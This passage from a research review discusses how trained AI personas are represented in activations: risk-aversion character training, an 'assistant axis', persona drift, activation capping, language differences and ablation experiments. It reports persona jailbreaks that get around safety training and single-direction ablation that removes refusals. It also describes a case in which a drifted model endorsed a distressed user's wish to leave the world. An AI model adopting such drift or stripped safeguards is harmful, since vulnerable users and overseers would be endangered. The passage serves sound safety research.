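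All four models acted risk-averse when they had the constitution in the prompt. With training, both Gemma models changed little for about the first two million tokens, then improved sharply and came close to their prompted teachers. The Qwen models improved early but stopped improving well short of their teachers. In Gemma, risk aversion about money carried over strongly to hours of computing time, and more weakly to lives saved and to money for someone else.

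Changing the form of the question changed the ranking. The researchers hid the decision inside a longer piece of work, required a tool call, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the menu of options. The best character-trained Qwen models made the target choice in 90% and 95% of cases, compared with 46 to 57% for models trained directly on answers to the benchmark's questions. Among the Gemma models, those trained on the benchmark did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

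The Qwen figures may not show that training instilled the character deeply. They come from the best of 12 versions, and Qwen leaned towards the cautious choice before training, so some of the success could be caution it already had. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point of indifference, so it had learned to avoid risk without learning how much to avoid.

Statements about what the agent *is* ("I am risk-averse") worked better than procedures for particular situations in all four models. Worked examples usually made results worse. Training also unintentionally increased the preference for immediate rewards in all four models.

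### The axis between the assistant and its other roles

A trained character may also slip during a conversation without anyone attacking it. *The Assistant Axis* measures this for the ordinary assistant character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Christina Lu's team had each model play 275 roles and answer 240 questions in each under a choice of five system prompts. They then averaged each role's activations over the answers that a judge considered in character. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the assistant. Analysts and reviewers were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and the order was very similar across the three models (correlations above 0.92).

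The axis itself is a difference of means:

axis = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human name and a past. Qwen, for example, said it was born in São Paulo when asked to act as an economist. Steering towards the assistant made the models resist jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona to get around safety training. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89% of the time.

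To look for drift, Lu's team had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. They drifted most when the user pressed them to reflect on themselves, asked what their experience was like, disclosed distress or asked for writing in a particular voice.

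Drift did not always lead to harm, because a benign persona such as an angel can be as far from the assistant as a demon. But the further a model's first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered a harmful question next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one conversation, Llama eventually told a distressed user that it wanted to be their only connection, then endorsed their wish to leave the world behind.

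### Holding the activations in place

Lu's team steadied the models with activation capping, which sets a minimum value along the axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the minimum, then

h → h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v

When h·v is above τ, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. When it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the value up to τ. The earlier toy numbers show how this differs from steering and ablation, here with τ = 1:

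| Value along the direction | After steering by 1.41 | After ablation | After capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.12 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.12 | 3.54 | 0 | 2.12 |

Capping does not change tokens that are already assistant-like, much as Herbster's best methods did not change tokens that were already honest. The team set τ at the 25th percentile of values across all the roles, which is about the assistant's normal value. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% with no loss on four tests of ability. When they replayed the troubling conversations, the capped models suggested that the user also seek other people's company.

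The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona. The conversations support this, since the model moved without a jailbreak. But two details suggest a somewhat stronger tether. First, the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous turn. So the model seems to respond mostly to what it has just read, and less to a shift that builds up inside it. Second, after one successful jailbreak, a series of practical questions brought Qwen back to the assistant end, where it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

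Nobody knows yet whether Maiya's recipe would make a character more stable. His team tested the trained models in chats of only two turns. Testing the released adapters on the therapy and philosophy conversations is an obvious next step, although commenters on *A list of research directions in character training* doubt that results from 7-billion-parameter models carry over to the strongest ones.

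### The same assistant in 31 languages

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis in 31 languages in Qwen3 32B, using translated prompts. Two separate English runs gave axes with a cosine of 0.97. The other languages' cosines with English averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Noise can't account for Swahili's low cosine, because two Swahili runs gave axes with a cosine of 0.89.

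The match was closer for languages that are common on the web, with Chinese as the main exception. The Chinese direction had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one, even though the assistant and the other roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may include a habit of following rules that the English one lacks, since Qwen3 models avoid some political topics in Chinese. They could not check this because they had no access to the training data.

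An English cap would alter normal answers in all 30 other languages, because the assistant's ordinary state in each was already below the English minimum. The difference between languages mattered much less for steering. Pushing the model away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than pushing along the English axis. As with sibling models, directions at quite different angles had similar effects.

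Users in different languages may therefore meet somewhat different assistants, and testing a character only in English does not show whether it holds up in Swahili. Maiya's and Dhoot's teams reported no comparison between languages.

### Does removal by one direction mean a trait is shallow?

If deleting one direction removes a trait, the trait may be only a superficial result of training. Emergent misalignment offers some support for this inference. Ablating a single direction can remove much of it, and in GPT-4o a brief retraining on harmless examples also removed it, which is a second sign of shallowness.

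Refusal is a strong counterexample. Ablating one direction removed nearly all of the finished Llama model's refusals of harmful requests, although its developers had trained that behaviour thoroughly. After Glass and colleagues suppressed refusal with a weight edit, fine-tuning on data with very few refusals restored most of it on average, but reinforcement learning did not. Still, the recovery from so few examples suggests that the behaviour was not superficial.

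A model's robustness to pressure can lie largely along one activation direction. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), researchers trained Gemma 2 27B on moral reasoning and tested it with prompts that imposed a persona. They then took one vector from the change that training had caused and added it to the untrained model at a single layer. This reproduced about 83% of the average gain in robustness, or 94% when attacks framed as fiction were excluded. The experiment shows that the direction is sufficient for most of the gain, but it didn't test whether deleting the direction from the trained model would undo the gain. If one direction can carry most of a model's resistance to pressure, a trait with a simple representation isn't necessarily fragile.

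If ablating a single direction removes a trait, that is good evidence that the model represents the trait compactly, but weak evidence about the trait's depth. Many layers can contribute to a trait and still write it along the same direction, where later layers read it. Ablation blocks the reading but leaves all those contributions in the weights. Arguing with the model or training it further affects it quite differently.

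### Does resistance to a direction mean the character is deep?

Two results are consistent with the opposite inference, that post-training builds a character that resists injected traits. When Drake and Eberstadt added the insecure-code direction to Qwen2.5 32B, the ordinary assistant gave no misaligned answers, while the base model gave some. In OLMo, preference tuning roughly halved the effect of the assistant's own evil vector. Lambert reports similar resistance to training, with Qwen's built-in personality harder to edit out than Llama's or Gemma's.

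But the same Qwen2.5 32B assistant did give misaligned answers when Drake and Eberstadt added an evil vector of equal length. The earlier result therefore showed resistance to one direction, which probably fitted that model badly, and not to malice in general. This is the strongest evidence against the inference, because the model, the vector length and the trait being judged were the same in both cases.

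A model's resistance to one method is weak evidence that it will resist others. Dhoot's Qwen models barely became risk-averse through training, yet they adopted risk aversion as readily as Gemma when a prompt described it. Apparent resistance to steering may even reflect only the scale of a model's activations, which are much larger in some models than in others. Maiya's team needed a steering strength of 525 in Gemma and 0.7 in Llama to get similar answers, but this doesn't mean Gemma's character is 750 times deeper.

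A fair test of resistance would therefore use a direction known to work in that model, scale the steering vector to the length of the model's activations, and count only coherent answers. It should also compare the model with an earlier version of itself, as the OLMo experiment did. The 33 released adapters would suit this test well. For each one, a researcher could measure how much of the character disappears when its best single direction is deleted, and how large an opposing vector must be to change it. Comparing these two measures with how well the character survives long conversations, work emails and further training would show whether either predicts the character's depth.
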